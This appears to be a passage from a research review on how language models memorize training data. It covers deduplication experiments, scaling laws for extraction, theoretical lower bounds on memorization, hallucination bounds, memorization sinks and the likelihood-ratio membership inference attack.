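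Near-duplicates need another method, because a different date or place name breaks an exact match. Lee and colleagues represented each document by the set of five-token sequences it contains. The similarity *s* of two documents is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either one. Computing this for every pair would take far too long, so they used MinHash, which gives similar documents numerical signatures that are likely to match in places. With their settings, the method selects a pair for closer comparison with probability 1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰. That probability is about 99.5% for a similarity of 0.8, 30% for 0.7 and 0.04% for 0.5. A selected pair counts as near-duplicates if turning one document into the other takes fewer edits than a fifth of the longer one's length.

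About 3% of C4's documents were near-duplicates by this definition. Many were computer-generated pages, such as flight advertisements that differed only in cities and dates. In RealNews, a collection of news articles, the share was nearly 14%, partly because different websites had published the same articles with small changes.

The researchers trained three 1.5-billion-parameter models, one on the original C4 and one on each deduplicated version. They generated 100,000 samples from each model without a prompt and measured the share of tokens in passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data.

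| Training data | Copied tokens after one pass | Copied tokens after two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| C4 without near-duplicate documents | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| C4 without repeated 50-token passages | 0.138% | 0.168% |

Deduplication reduced copying by a factor of between 6 and 14. The training data differed only in the removal of duplicates, so the duplicates must have caused most of the copying. A correlation between how often text is duplicated and how often a model outputs it would be weaker evidence, because it could arise from boilerplate being both widely copied and easy to predict. Both deduplicated models still predicted new text about as well as the original model, except for text that had duplicates in the original training data.

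Lee and colleagues prompted models trained on the original C4 and on deduplicated versions of it with the first 32 tokens of various documents. When a document had duplicates in the original C4, the model trained on that collection closely reproduced the continuation more than 40% of the time. The deduplicated models reproduced continuations much less often, but they also copied more from documents that had duplicates in the original C4 than from those that didn't.

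Deduplication was already common when *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) introduced a model with 20 billion parameters. Every larger publicly known model except GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 either used some form of deduplication or had too little documentation to tell.

### Ten copies and a thousand times the output

In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) measured how the number of copies of a passage in the training data affects how often a model generates it. They generated text from models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and counted how often 100-character training passages appeared in the output. On average, the models produced a passage with 10 copies about 1,000 times as often as one with a single copy. A model that picked passages at random from its training data would produce it only ten times as often.

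The pattern was similar for other passage lengths and sampling methods. Larger models reproduced more training passages at every number of copies. Training for twice as many passes over the data roughly tripled the output of training passages, whether they had few copies or many. In all these settings, the models very rarely reproduced passages that appeared only once in the training data.

Kandpal and colleagues did not establish what causes the disproportionate increase. Part of the cause is probably that a passage's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If extra copies raise the probability of every token in a 25-token passage from 60% to 80%, the whole passage becomes about 1,300 times as probable.

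The researchers also tested the second half of the GPT-2 attack, which picks out memorized passages from the generated text. They tried three of that study's rankings on passages generated by one model. The best ranking scored as high as 0.90 for passages with many copies, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but all three were close to chance for passages with one copy.

But an average over all single-copy passages can hide a few that are easy to recognize. With a strict cutoff that wrongly flagged only 1 in 1,000 new passages, the best ranking caught about 10% of single-copy passages, compared with 60% of those with many copies. This ranking compares the model's perplexity with another model's, so it roughly approximates counterfactual memorization. The study didn't examine what distinguished the 10% it caught.

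To measure deduplication's effect, Kandpal and colleagues generated a million samples from two of the models that Lee's team had trained. The model trained on the original C4 produced 1,427,212 different 400-character sequences from its training data. The model trained without repeated 50-token passages produced 68,090, about 21 times fewer. The ranking that compares two models worked almost as well on these remaining copied sequences, scoring 0.87 instead of 0.88. The researchers suspected that sequences still reproduced after deduplication are unusual, but they didn't test this. Their experiments covered only text, and later researchers asked whether duplicated pictures have the same effect on image generators.

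### Three log-linear relations

Carlini and colleagues measured these effects on a larger scale in the 2022 study that introduced the standard extraction test. They used the GPT-Neo models, which range from 125 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile, a public 825 GB text collection. Because the training data was public, the researchers could take prompts directly from it instead of hoping the models would produce memorized text by chance.

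A random sample of the Pile would contain hardly any passages with hundreds of copies, so the researchers grouped passages by number of copies, such as 6 to 8 or 724 to 861, and picked 1,000 from each group. They did this for ten passage lengths between 50 and 500 tokens, which gave about 500,000 passages. The model received all but the last 50 tokens of each passage and had to reproduce those 50 exactly.

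The share of passages that the models completed rose with the logarithm of three quantities, so each doubling of a quantity added about the same number of percentage points.

- **Model size:** a model with ten times as many parameters could complete 19 percentage points more of the passages, or about 6 points per doubling.
- **Number of copies:** the share rose steadily between 2 and 900 copies. It was low for passages with only a few copies, but not zero.
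- **Length of the prompt:** the largest model completed 33% of the passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt, or about 10 points per doubling.

These relations describe the range that the researchers tested. They can't continue indefinitely, because the share can't exceed 100%.

Larger models are also better at predicting text they have never seen, which could have explained the effect of size. To check, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on different web pages. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases, and its larger versions did barely better than its smaller ones. So most of the effect of size came from memorization. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026)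 supports this with data that have no statistical pattern to learn. Larger models memorized such data faster, and the amount they could memorize grew in proportion to their parameter count.

The 33% and 65% figures are high because the researchers deliberately included many heavily copied passages. They also tested passages chosen at random from the Pile, and estimated that the largest model could complete at least 1% of the Pile that GPT-2 could not. Larger models and longer prompts also led to more extraction from these random passages.

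The GPT-2 study had already shown that the prompt affects recall. After "3.14159", GPT-2 gave the first 25 digits of pi correctly, but after "pi is 3.14159" it gave 799. It also couldn't reliably reproduce any of the 273 memorized passages from the set with web-page openings when given the same short opening again, but it reproduced nearly all of them when given all the text before the memorized part. A long prompt makes the right continuation more probable without adding to what the model has stored. The number of copies a passage needs before a tester can extract it therefore depends on how much of the passage the tester already has.

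### Exceptions to the effect of copies

Passages with more copies in the training data are more likely to be recalled on average, but there are exceptions. The largest GPT-Neo model completed some passages that had very few copies. Most of these passages were easy to continue, such as code that follows a regular pattern. The model failed on others that had thousands of copies, often because it got an unimportant character wrong, which counts as a failure under exact matching.

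Content had a clearer effect in T5, a family of models that learn to fill in missing tokens instead of continuing a text. Carlini and colleagues counted a passage as memorized if T5 filled all the gaps correctly. T5 models with more parameters again memorized more, but the number of copies predicted memorization less reliably. Passages with 138 to 158 copies were more likely to be memorized than passages with 159 to 196, and the difference was too large to be chance. Most passages in the first group were mainly spaces and line breaks, which are easy to fill in.

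T5 also memorized much less overall. A T5 model with 3 billion parameters memorized 3.5% of passages with 100 copies, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 53.6% of them from 150-token prompts. The two models were tested on different tasks, which may account for part of the gap.

The researchers then returned to the three models that Lee's team had trained and sorted passages by their number of copies in the original C4. The model trained on the original data completed 3.6% of passages with fewer than 35 copies, and the model trained without repeated 50-token passages completed 1.2%. Deduplication helped for passages with up to about 100 copies, but not for those with more. The deduplicated models completed passages with at least 408 copies in the original data significantly more often than passages with fewer.

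If deduplication had left one copy of every passage and no near-copies, the models should have seen each passage equally often, however many copies there were originally. Carlini and colleagues suggest that some near-copies remained, since any method that can process hundreds of gigabytes will miss some. Another possibility is that text with hundreds of copies tends to be simpler, which would make it easier to complete however thoroughly the data was deduplicated. This comparison can't separate the two explanations.

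Results for OPT, a family of models from Meta, were also hard to interpret. OPT had trained on a deduplicated collection that overlapped with the Pile. An OPT model with 66 billion parameters completed a smaller share of the Pile passages than the smallest GPT-Neo model, which had 125 million. Careful data preparation might explain this, but so might differences between the two collections. The researchers couldn't tell which was responsible because they had no access to OPT's exact training data.

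### What later studies corrected

Most of these studies compared passages that happened to occur different numbers of times, so differences in content could have influenced the results. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Hubble* by randomly choosing how many copies of each passage to include, from 0 to 256. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They found that memorization depends on the number of copies relative to the size of the training data, so a count such as 33 can't carry over from GPT-2 to a model trained on much more text.

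The structure of a passage also affects how many copies it takes for a model to memorize it. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) compared passages with similar numbers of copies and measured the complexity of the model's internal representation of each. With a moderate number of copies, sufficiently large models memorized complex passages less often than simple ones, while smaller models memorized them more often.

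*Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) also found that word-for-word recall rose with repetition but remained low for passages with few copies in the training data. It tested 3-billion-parameter models trained to fill in a missing middle section from the surrounding text.

Repetition may have little visible effect even on a model's loss when a sentence has fewer than 1,000 copies. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, used two families of models with public training data, so he could count each sentence's copies exactly. He tested whether one of the models, with 1 billion parameters, had a lower loss on sentences from novels than on altered versions that weren't in its training data. The test scored 0.66 for sentences with 1 to 9 copies, 0.59 for 10 to 99 and 0.57 for 100 to 999, where 0.5 is chance. It reached 0.83 only for famous lines,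 which typically had about 1,200 copies. But there were only twelve of these lines, and the model might find them easy for reasons other than the number of copies. The test measured loss on sentences of 10 to 16 words, so it doesn't show how many copies a model needs to reproduce a longer passage.

Training methods can also weaken the effect of repetition. *Apertus* (2025) describes two open models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained with Goldfish Loss. This method leaves selected tokens out of the loss, so the model doesn't learn to predict every token of a repeated passage from the ones before it. The developers planted book passages in the training data and found no word-for-word memorization at any number of repetitions they tested, up to 128, even with prompts of up to 5,000 tokens.

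## 2020 to 2025: Whether learning from few examples requires storing them whole

Feldman's 2019 theorem explains why an accurate classifier would memorize the label of an atypical example, but not why a language model would memorize a phone number. Yet small language models have memorized random numbers that occurred once in their training data, even though those numbers didn't help them predict any other text.

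Starting in 2020, theorists asked whether an accurate model could leave such details out. On some artificial tasks, any learning algorithm that comes close to the best possible accuracy must store most of the information in many of its training examples. It needs to store less as the data include more examples of the same kind.

### Why a learner would keep useless details

Suppose a learning algorithm has seen one letter from a company and must later recognize other letters from it. The letter contains a phone number. The number is worth keeping if it belongs to the company's switchboard, because it will then appear in every letter, but a customer's number will probably never appear again. The algorithm can't tell which it is from a single letter, so the safest choice is to keep it. With ten letters, the algorithm could keep whatever recurs and drop the rest.

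In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021) built two artificial tasks around this problem. As in Feldman's model, the data come from many subpopulations, and the argument depends on singletons. Each example has up to *d* bits.

**Cluster labelling** is a simplified form of image recognition. Each subpopulation has a small, randomly chosen set of features with fixed values. The remaining features are set by coin flip in each new example. The algorithm has to identify which subpopulation a new example came from.

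In one version, examples have 1,000 features, and each feature has a 17% chance of being fixed. Two examples from the same subpopulation then agree on about 585 features: the 170 fixed ones and half of the other 830. Two examples from different subpopulations agree on about 500, give or take 16. The difference is large enough to identify the right subpopulation, but each of the 1,000 features contributes only a little to it. With one example per subpopulation, the best method is to compare the new example with every stored example and choose the closest match. An algorithm given the list of fixed features could store a few of them and discard everything else.

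**Next-symbol prediction** is a simplified form of language modelling. Each subpopulation has a reference string of *d* random bits. A training example identifies the subpopulation and contains the beginning of its string, cut off at a random point and with some bits randomly flipped. The algorithm must then predict the next bit after a different beginning of the same string. Since the test can involve any position, the algorithm needs every bit it saw, including the flipped ones, because it can't tell which bits are wrong.

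Even the best algorithm is wrong about 25% of the time on this task when no bits are flipped, because a singleton covers the tested position about half the time and the algorithm has to guess otherwise. The theorem therefore applies to algorithms whose accuracy is close to the best possible, which may itself be low.

### Counting the irrelevant bits

Every model that learns anything stores some information about its training data. To isolate the irrelevant part, Brown and colleagues imagine an observer who knows the distribution P that produced the data, including every fixed feature and reference string. The observer doesn't know X, the actual training examples. The measure is how much the observer's uncertainty about X falls after seeing the trained model M:

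I(X; M | P) = H(X | P) − H(X | M, P)

This is the mutual information between the data and the model, given the distribution. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, so a fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit. In the next-symbol task, the observer already knows the reference strings and is mainly uncertain about which bits were flipped at random. If one bit in ten is flipped, that uncertainty is about 0.47 bits per position, or about 235 bits for a 500-bit example. Information about which bits were flipped doesn't help to predict new examples.

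For *n* training examples of *d* bits each, the main result is:

I(X; M | P) = Ω(nd)

The symbol Ω means the left side is at least a constant fraction of *nd*, however large *n* and *d* are. The bound holds for every learning algorithm whose error is within a small constant of the lowest achievable. In the simplest case, there are as many training examples as subpopulations and the subpopulations are equally common, so about 37% of the examples are singletons.

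The result for next-symbol prediction is stronger. As an algorithm's error approaches the lowest achievable, its model must contain almost all the information in its singletons, including the flipped bits. For cluster labelling, the proof method can't show that a model must store more than about 72% of the singletons' bits, though Brown and colleagues conjecture that the true share is close to 100%.

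The proof treats learning as a game between two players. Alice has the singletons, and Bob has a new example from one of their subpopulations. Alice sends Bob a single message, which stands for the trained model, without knowing which example he has. Bob must answer using only that message and his example.

Suppose Alice has one string without flipped bits. If Bob can name the correct bit at any position her string covers, he can go through the positions in order and reconstruct the whole string. Her message must therefore contain about as much information as the string itself. Even if Bob is wrong at 1% of the covered positions, the message must contain at least 92% of the string's information.

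Since the proof doesn't depend on how the algorithm works, a better algorithm can't avoid the requirement. Model compression and differential privacy both limit memorization, so they can reduce accuracy on these tasks. The examples that a model must store are also the most likely to be sensitive, because they are unique members of small groups.

The theory's main weakness is that it assumes subpopulations are independent, so a model can't learn from one which features matter in another. A language model trained on millions of letters has a lot of evidence that company slogans recur and customers' phone numbers usually don't. Brown and colleagues call independence a significant simplification for language and images. They believe weaker results would hold without it, as long as examples mix useful and irrelevant details that the algorithm can't tell apart, but they don't prove this. The theory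 therefore gives a reason why a model might store a phone number, but it doesn't show that an accurate language model has to.

### Recovering singletons from trained classifiers

A model can contain information that nobody knows how to extract. To see whether extraction was possible in practice, Brown and colleagues trained two ordinary classifiers, logistic regression (a simple linear method) and a small neural network, on cluster labelling with 500 examples, 500 subpopulations and 1,000 features.

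The attacker knew the label of a singleton and could see the probability the classifier gave that label for any input. One attack started from a random string and set each feature in turn to whichever value made the label more probable. The other tested each feature on many random strings and took a majority vote.

| Classifier | Errors on new examples from singletons' subpopulations | Wrong bits with step-by-step search | Wrong bits with majority vote |
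|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.7% | 0.0% | 33.1% |
| Neural network | 6.0% | 6.0% | 2.3% |

Random guessing would get 50% of the bits right. The better attack on each classifier recovered more than 97%, although most of the bits were random and unrelated to the label. In one training run, the attack recovered almost 90% of the singletons' bits from the neural network after about 750 training steps. At that point, the network still misclassified nearly every new example from the same subpopulations, so it had stored the singletons before it could generalize from them.

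The attack was easier than it would be on a language model because each subpopulation had its own label, which the attacker could use to ask about one particular singleton. A language model has no such label for a particular person's email.

### How more examples reduce what a model must store

Brown and colleagues' bounds become meaningless once a dataset has no singletons. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) analyzed the case where an algorithm has several examples of the same kind. Their basic task is to decide whether a new example belongs to the same cluster as *n* given examples.

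Their proof builds on the data processing inequality, which states that processing can't add information. A photocopy of a blurred photograph can't show more of the original scene than the photograph does. A *strong* data processing inequality also limits how much information can survive. Suppose A and B are related, and someone computes M from B alone. For some pairs A and B, there is a number ρ below 1 such that:

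I(M; A) ≤ ρ × I(M; B)

If M has to contain one bit of information about A, it must contain at least 1/ρ bits about B. When A and B are only weakly related, ρ is small and 1/ρ is large.

In the learning problem, M is the model, B is the training data and A is a new example from the cluster. To classify new examples with an error rate of α, the model needs at least C = (1 − 2α) log₂((1 − α)/α) bits of information about such an example. C is a third of a bit for an error rate of one in three, and about 6.5 bits for an error rate of 1%. The model must therefore contain at least C/ρ bits of information about its training data.

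Part of that information describes the cluster as a whole, which is what the algorithm is supposed to learn. A similar inequality limits this part. If θ is the centre of the cluster, the model's information about θ is at most a fraction τ of its information about the training data. (This τ is unrelated to the τ₁ in Feldman's earlier theorem.) Subtracting it leaves the information that is specific to the training examples:

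excess memorization = I(model; data) − I(model; θ) ≥ (1 − τ) × I(model; data) ≥ C × (1 − τ)/ρ

Excess memorization must therefore be at least on the order of (1 − τ)/ρ. Some versions of the theorem also subtract small terms for approximation errors.

Feldman and colleagues apply this to Gaussian clusters, in which every feature of an example is weakly correlated with the cluster's centre. Ignoring a constant, the correlation is λ = d^(−1/4), which is 0.1 when *d* is 10,000. With one training example, ρ is λ⁴, or 0.0001, and τ is λ², or 0.01, so the bound (1 − τ)/ρ is 0.99/0.0001 = 9,900, or roughly *d*. With *n* examples, the bound is (1 − λ²)/(λ⁴n), or roughly *d/n*. It falls because the average of several examples predicts the next one better, so the model needs less information about each.

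In Brown and colleagues' cluster-labelling task, the storage requirement falls much faster, in proportion to d/2^(2n). A coin-flip feature can be mistaken for a fixed one only if it has the same value in every example. Each additional example therefore roughly halves the number of coin-flip features that still look fixed, which makes each remaining candidate about twice as likely to be fixed. The algorithm then has fewer candidates and can store a smaller share of them, so one more example cuts the requirement to about a quarter.

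The table shows both rates for *d* = 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Examples from the cluster | Gaussian clusters: d/n | Clusters with fixed features: d/2^(2n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 bits | 2,500 bits |
| 2 | 5,000 bits | 625 bits |
| 4 | 2,500 bits | 39 bits |

The values are comparable only within each column, because the omitted constants can differ between the two tasks. With four examples instead of one, the requirement falls to a quarter for Gaussian clusters and to a sixty-fourth for clusters with fixed features.

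The right-hand column illustrates the rate and is not a guaranteed minimum, because the theorem covers only values of *n* up to a small multiple of log *d* and subtracts a term of order √d log d. That term is roughly 1,000 bits here, which is larger than the last two entries.

Simple algorithms come close to both bounds, so the bounds can't be much too low. For Gaussian clusters, an algorithm can average its examples and keep only about *d/n* of the features. This works as long as the number of examples is at most on the order of √d, or about 100 here. In a similar task with yes-or-no features, an algorithm needs almost no excess memorization once it has more than about √d log d examples, because it can then work out the cluster's centre.

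A dataset can require a lot of memorization even without singletons. Suppose it has *k* equally common clusters and about *k* log *k* examples. Few clusters are then likely to have only one example, but most have only about log *k* examples. Feldman and colleagues show that for Gaussian clusters, the total memorization required is still about *nd* bits, up to logarithmic factors.

The additional examples in these theorems are independent members of the same cluster, like different letters from one company. They reduce the need to store any one letter because a model can learn from them which of its details appear in the company's other letters. A model couldn't learn this from a thousand exact copies of the letter, so copies don't reduce the need to store it. They do make a passage easier to extract, as in the experiments on repetition.

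Feldman and colleagues connect their results to language models by analogy. A language model classifies contexts by the token that comes next. It represents similar contexts as nearby points, so unusual contexts form small clusters. Those clusters may not be Gaussian, and the theorems don't show how many bits a real language model must store.

### Combining details that each occurred once

Memorized details can also help outside their own subpopulation, as Zhou and colleagues found with sums of pictures. Their theory covers a linear model that predicts a weighted sum of features, much as a shopping total is the sum of the prices. If the model has learned the prices of milk and bread from many receipts, it can work out the price of an unusual cheese from one receipt that also includes them. It might learn the price of a rare wine from another receipt. It can then predict the total for the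 cheese and the wine together, even if nobody has ever bought both.

This works because most training examples contain at most one rare feature. If the totals on the training receipts contain random errors, the estimated price of an item seen only once includes the error from its receipt. The prediction error for a new combination of items therefore grows with the number of items in it that were seen only once.

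Zhou and colleagues tested the idea on neural networks that had to add three handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The training data contained 32,000 sets of three digits, with 0 the most common digit and 9 the rarest. Every set of three in the test data included at least one 9, and most of these combinations had not appeared in training. Networks that processed each digit separately before combining the results did well. A network that processed the three images together, as if they were the colour channels of one image, did much worse.

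The test on new combinations of characters seen only once used ten characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets, and gave each one a value from 0 to 9. Weight decay is a form of regularization that penalizes large parameters. The table compares networks trained without it, which memorized the training data, with networks trained with strong weight decay.

| How the network combines the pictures | Test loss without weight decay | Test loss with strong weight decay |
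|---|---|---|
| Adds three separate predictions | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Applies a linear layer to separate features | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Applies a two-layer network to separate features | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Processes all three pictures together | 22.97 | 23.65 |

Weight decay raised the training loss only slightly, to between 0.02 and 0.05, but made the test loss several times higher in the three networks that could combine separate pictures. The fourth network fitted its training data but still failed on new combinations, so memorization helps only if the network's design lets it reuse what it has memorized.

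The test used the same ten Omniglot pictures as the training data, so the networks didn't have to recognize new drawings of the characters. They also needed only a number for each picture, which takes far less storage than the picture. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model must store whole examples. Zhou and colleagues add that memorization can hurt composition if a rare feature has the wrong label or happens to occur with an unrelated one.

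### Facts that appear once and errors about facts that never appear

Many facts follow no pattern. A person's birthday can't be worked out from other people's birthdays, so a model has to memorize it. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) starts from the observation that many realistic tasks require a model both to learn general rules and to memorize facts.

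The share of facts that appear only once in the training data also helps predict how often a model will state false ones. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the example of training data in which 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once. They expect a base model, one trained only to predict text, to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

Facts that appear only once can be used to estimate how many facts are missing from the training data, though they aren't necessarily the ones the model gets wrong. If a fifth of the facts in a large sample appear only once, the chance that the next fact will be new is also about a fifth, which statisticians call the Good–Turing estimate. In Feldman's Zipf example, about 17% of the training examples are singletons, and about 17% of new examples come from subpopulations that never appeared in training.

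To turn missing facts into a minimum error rate, Kalai and colleagues use the language model as a classifier. It has to separate valid statements from false ones in an equal mixture of the two, and it accepts a statement if the model gives it a high enough probability. They prove that:

error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − (valid statements / false statements) − (calibration error)

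Each person has one correct birthday and 364 incorrect ones, so the middle term is small. If a person's birthday never appeared in training, the classifier can't accept the correct date without also accepting the incorrect ones. If it rejects every date for such people, and their birthdays make up 20% of the valid statements, it misclassifies 10% of the whole mixture, which implies an error rate of about 20% in generated text.

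A model can avoid the limit by always answering "I don't know" or by only repeating its training data. Neither strategy matches the distribution of real text, which is the main aim of training. The calibration term measures one kind of mismatch, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it is small in base models. Later training can change this, so the limit doesn't apply directly to finished chatbots.

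*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which presented the original version of this result, found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors about facts that tend to appear more than once. That version depends on assumptions about how facts are distributed. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one form of the bound becomes uninformative when the training collection is too large relative to the number of unseen statements. Another form avoids this problem but requires a further assumption about probabilities.

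These results set a minimum on errors even for a model that remembers every fact it has seen. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) finds that, under its assumptions, having too little memory for all those facts is a further cause of errors, because even the best use of that memory leads a model to state falsehoods.

### Separating memorized text from general ability

If a model's performance depends on the details it stores, removing them should make it worse. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) tested how easily memorized text can be removed. They trained language models on short children's stories and repeated 100 of the stories 128 times. In another version of the data, they added a canary of random tokens to each of the 100 repeated stories, so the canaries were atypical but not rare.

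After training, the researchers tried to find the neurons responsible for the memorized text and switch them off. One of their two methods removed the canaries effectively and did little damage to the model's predictions on other stories. Both methods did more damage when they targeted the repeated stories. These stories resemble the rest of the training data, so the model probably stores them partly in the same neurons it uses for language in general.

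The canary result is compatible with Feldman and Zhang's finding that removing memorized pictures lowers accuracy, because many of their pictures resembled pictures in the test set, while a random canary resembles nothing that the model will later have to predict. In the canary experiment, the researchers also knew which sequences were canaries. Storage is necessary in Brown and colleagues' tasks because the learning algorithm doesn't have that kind of information.

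Ghosal and colleagues then tried to separate memorized text from general ability during training. In their simplest attempt, repeated text updated only certain neurons and other text updated the rest. This made the model worse at predicting new text, and removing the neurons reserved for repeated text made it worse still.

Their own method, memorization sinks, lets all text update the shared neurons. In the small models, 70% of the neurons in certain layers were shared and the other 30% were sinks. Each sequence has an identifier that activates the same group of sinks whenever the sequence appears. Training on other sequences rarely changes those sinks, so details specific to one sequence can build up there, while patterns common to many sequences build up in the shared neurons. After training, the researchers remove all the sinks.

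They tested the method on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, using a mixture of web text and repeated children's stories. In ordinary training, the loss on repeated stories was much lower than on new ones. Removing the sinks closed at least half of this gap. The models still predicted new text about as well as after ordinary training, so they kept the benefit of training on repeated stories while memorizing the individual stories less.

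This shows that much of the memorization of repeated text is avoidable, but it doesn't contradict the lower bounds, which apply when an algorithm has few examples of a kind. The models had many similar stories to learn from. The method also needs identifiers that show when a sequence is repeated. It could handle errors in about 10% of them but worked much less well with 50%. The researchers measured loss and didn't test whether a determined attacker could still extract the stories.

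### Information that a model stores but doesn't reveal

Mutual information measures everything about the training data that someone with unlimited computing power could infer from a model. An attacker with limited time and methods may recover much less. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, step-by-step search recovered every bit of the singletons from logistic regression, while the majority vote got a third of them wrong. The classifier contained the same information in both cases. Brown and colleagues state that their theorems don't guarantee that anyone can efficiently reconstruct the data.

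Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, draws a related distinction between a model's storage, which is the information it contains about its training labels, and its expression, which is how much its predictions on new inputs depend on the particular training sample. Nikolaou proves that all models that perfectly fit the same noisy labels store the same amount of label noise.

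In one example, five methods fitted nearly all of 4,096 training labels, about 15% of which were wrong. By Nikolaou's formula, a perfect fit requires storing about 2,400 bits of label noise. Yet the methods' error exceeded the unavoidable minimum by amounts ranging from 0.1 to 13.1 percentage points. The best method kept a table of its training examples but used it only for exact matches. For any other input, it took a majority vote among similar examples, so its predictions on new inputs revealed almost nothing about individual labels. This result concerns labels, not how much of a whole example a model would reveal.

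Whether memorization is necessary also depends on how it is defined and on the form of the model. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure Inequalities* (2026) reviews results in which memorization is unavoidable for some types of model but avoidable after suitable randomized compression. Brown and colleagues' bounds cover compressed models on the tasks they studied, but no comparable theorem covers language models trained on real text.

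## 2021 to 2026: Atypical examples are the easiest to recognise as training data

A text can be easy for a language model to predict because the model trained on it, or because it trained on many similar texts. Counts of reproduced passages usually combine these two effects, which helps explain why they include so many licences and so much boilerplate. In 2021, researchers began to subtract how well a model could predict a text without having trained on it. The examples that then stood out were mostly atypical, such as pages in mixed languages or news reports of specific events. Someone with enough computing power can sometimes tell that a model trained on such an example even if the model almost never reproduces it.

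### What a single document adds

In their 2021 study of counterfactual memorization, Zhang and colleagues compared models trained with and without each document to measure its effect. They did this for news articles, general web pages and Wikipedia. Chance differences between training runs can hide the effect of one document, so they used 400 models for each collection. To check that this was enough, they split the models into separate groups and ranked the documents with each group. The rankings already agreed closely with about 100 models per group.

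News reports of specific events ranked below the oddly formatted and multilingual pages at the top of the scale. A report about a Texas school that withdrew a student's suspension scored 0.28, meaning that training on it raised the models' accuracy on it by 28 percentage points. Templated pages scored low even on Wikipedia, where many articles about small communities in Virginia differ only in the names of the place and county.

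Whole websites followed the same pattern. The United Nations Digital Library, which has many multilingual documents, and a site with television listings both scored high. A site that uses one template for every US postal code scored very low. A news commentary site also scored very low relative to other news sites, possibly because it often quotes articles that are also in the collection.

A document's score is the difference between models' accuracy with and without training on it, so a document can score low because it is too easy to need memorizing or too hard to learn. If models predict 95% of the tokens in a templated report without training on it and 97% with training, the report scores 0.02. A garbled page on which accuracy rises from 5% to 8% scores 0.03, while a news report on which it rises from 30% to 55% scores 0.25. Zhang and colleagues measured how easy each document was by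 adding the two accuracies, and found that memorization peaked at intermediate difficulty. The most memorized documents were therefore unusual enough that models couldn't predict them well after training only on other documents, but regular enough to learn.

The amount of training also matters. The models began to overfit after about five passes over the data, and the researchers kept training them for up to 60. By then, nearly every news document had scored above 0.1 at some point, though 85% had never scored above 0.2.

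Zhang and colleagues also measured how training on one document affected accuracy on documents outside the training data. A report on a turkey meat recall scored 0.21, and training on it raised accuracy on another website's report of the same recall by 3.6 percentage points. But documents that scored above 0.4 tended to have much less influence on others. Many were low-quality text that would not help to predict another document. This resembles Feldman's distinction between singletons worth memorizing and useless outliers, although the influence of some documents may have gone unnoticed because the test collection had nothing similar.

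### The likelihood-ratio attack

Zhang and colleagues could calculate these scores because they controlled the training, but an attacker usually has access to only one finished model. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), Carlini, Chien and colleagues tested the simplest membership inference attack, which guesses that an example was in the training data if the model's loss on it is low. They used an image classifier trained on half of the CIFAR-10 pictures. The attack was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

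Despite that figure, a low loss was unreliable evidence that a picture had been in the training data. Among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, which should have been the safest guesses, only 48% had been in the training data. Many pictures have a low loss just because they are easy. A high loss was much more informative, since none of the 1% of pictures with the highest loss had been in the training data.

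Carlini and colleagues therefore developed the likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, which judges each example against its own difficulty. It has four steps:

1. Train many models on random samples of similar data, so that half of them train on the example in question and half don't. These are called shadow models.
2. Record the probability *p* that each shadow model gives to the correct label, and convert it to φ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)). The converted values, called logits, roughly follow a bell curve, while the probabilities themselves don't.
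3. Fit one bell curve to the logits of the models that trained on the example and another to the logits of those that didn't.
4. Compute the logit of the model under attack, and divide the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second.

Λ = p(logit | trained on the example) / p(logit | not trained on the example)

A ratio far above 1 suggests that the example was in the training data. The table uses invented numbers for two photographs and assumes that every bell curve has a standard deviation of 1.

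| | Unusual frog | Ordinary truck |
|---|---|---|
| Average logit without training on it | −1.4 (*p* = 20%) | 4.6 (*p* = 99%) |
| Average logit after training on it | 2.2 (*p* = 90%) | 5.0 (*p* = 99.3%) |
| Logit of the model under attack | 2.2 (*p* = 90%) | 5.0 (*p* = 99.3%) |
| Likelihood ratio | more than 600 | about 1.1 |

The truck has the lower loss, so the simple attack would rate it as more likely than the frog to be training data. Under LiRA, the truck's low loss is almost no evidence either way, because models that never trained on the truck do nearly as well. A probability of 90% for the frog would be very unlikely unless the model had trained on that photograph.

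Carlini and colleagues also changed how researchers judge such attacks. Suppose one attack identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, while another is right 50.05% of the time about each person. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is a real threat to anyone's privacy. The researchers therefore limited the false-positive rate, which is the share of examples outside the training data that an attack wrongly flags, and measured the share of training examples the attack finds within that limit.

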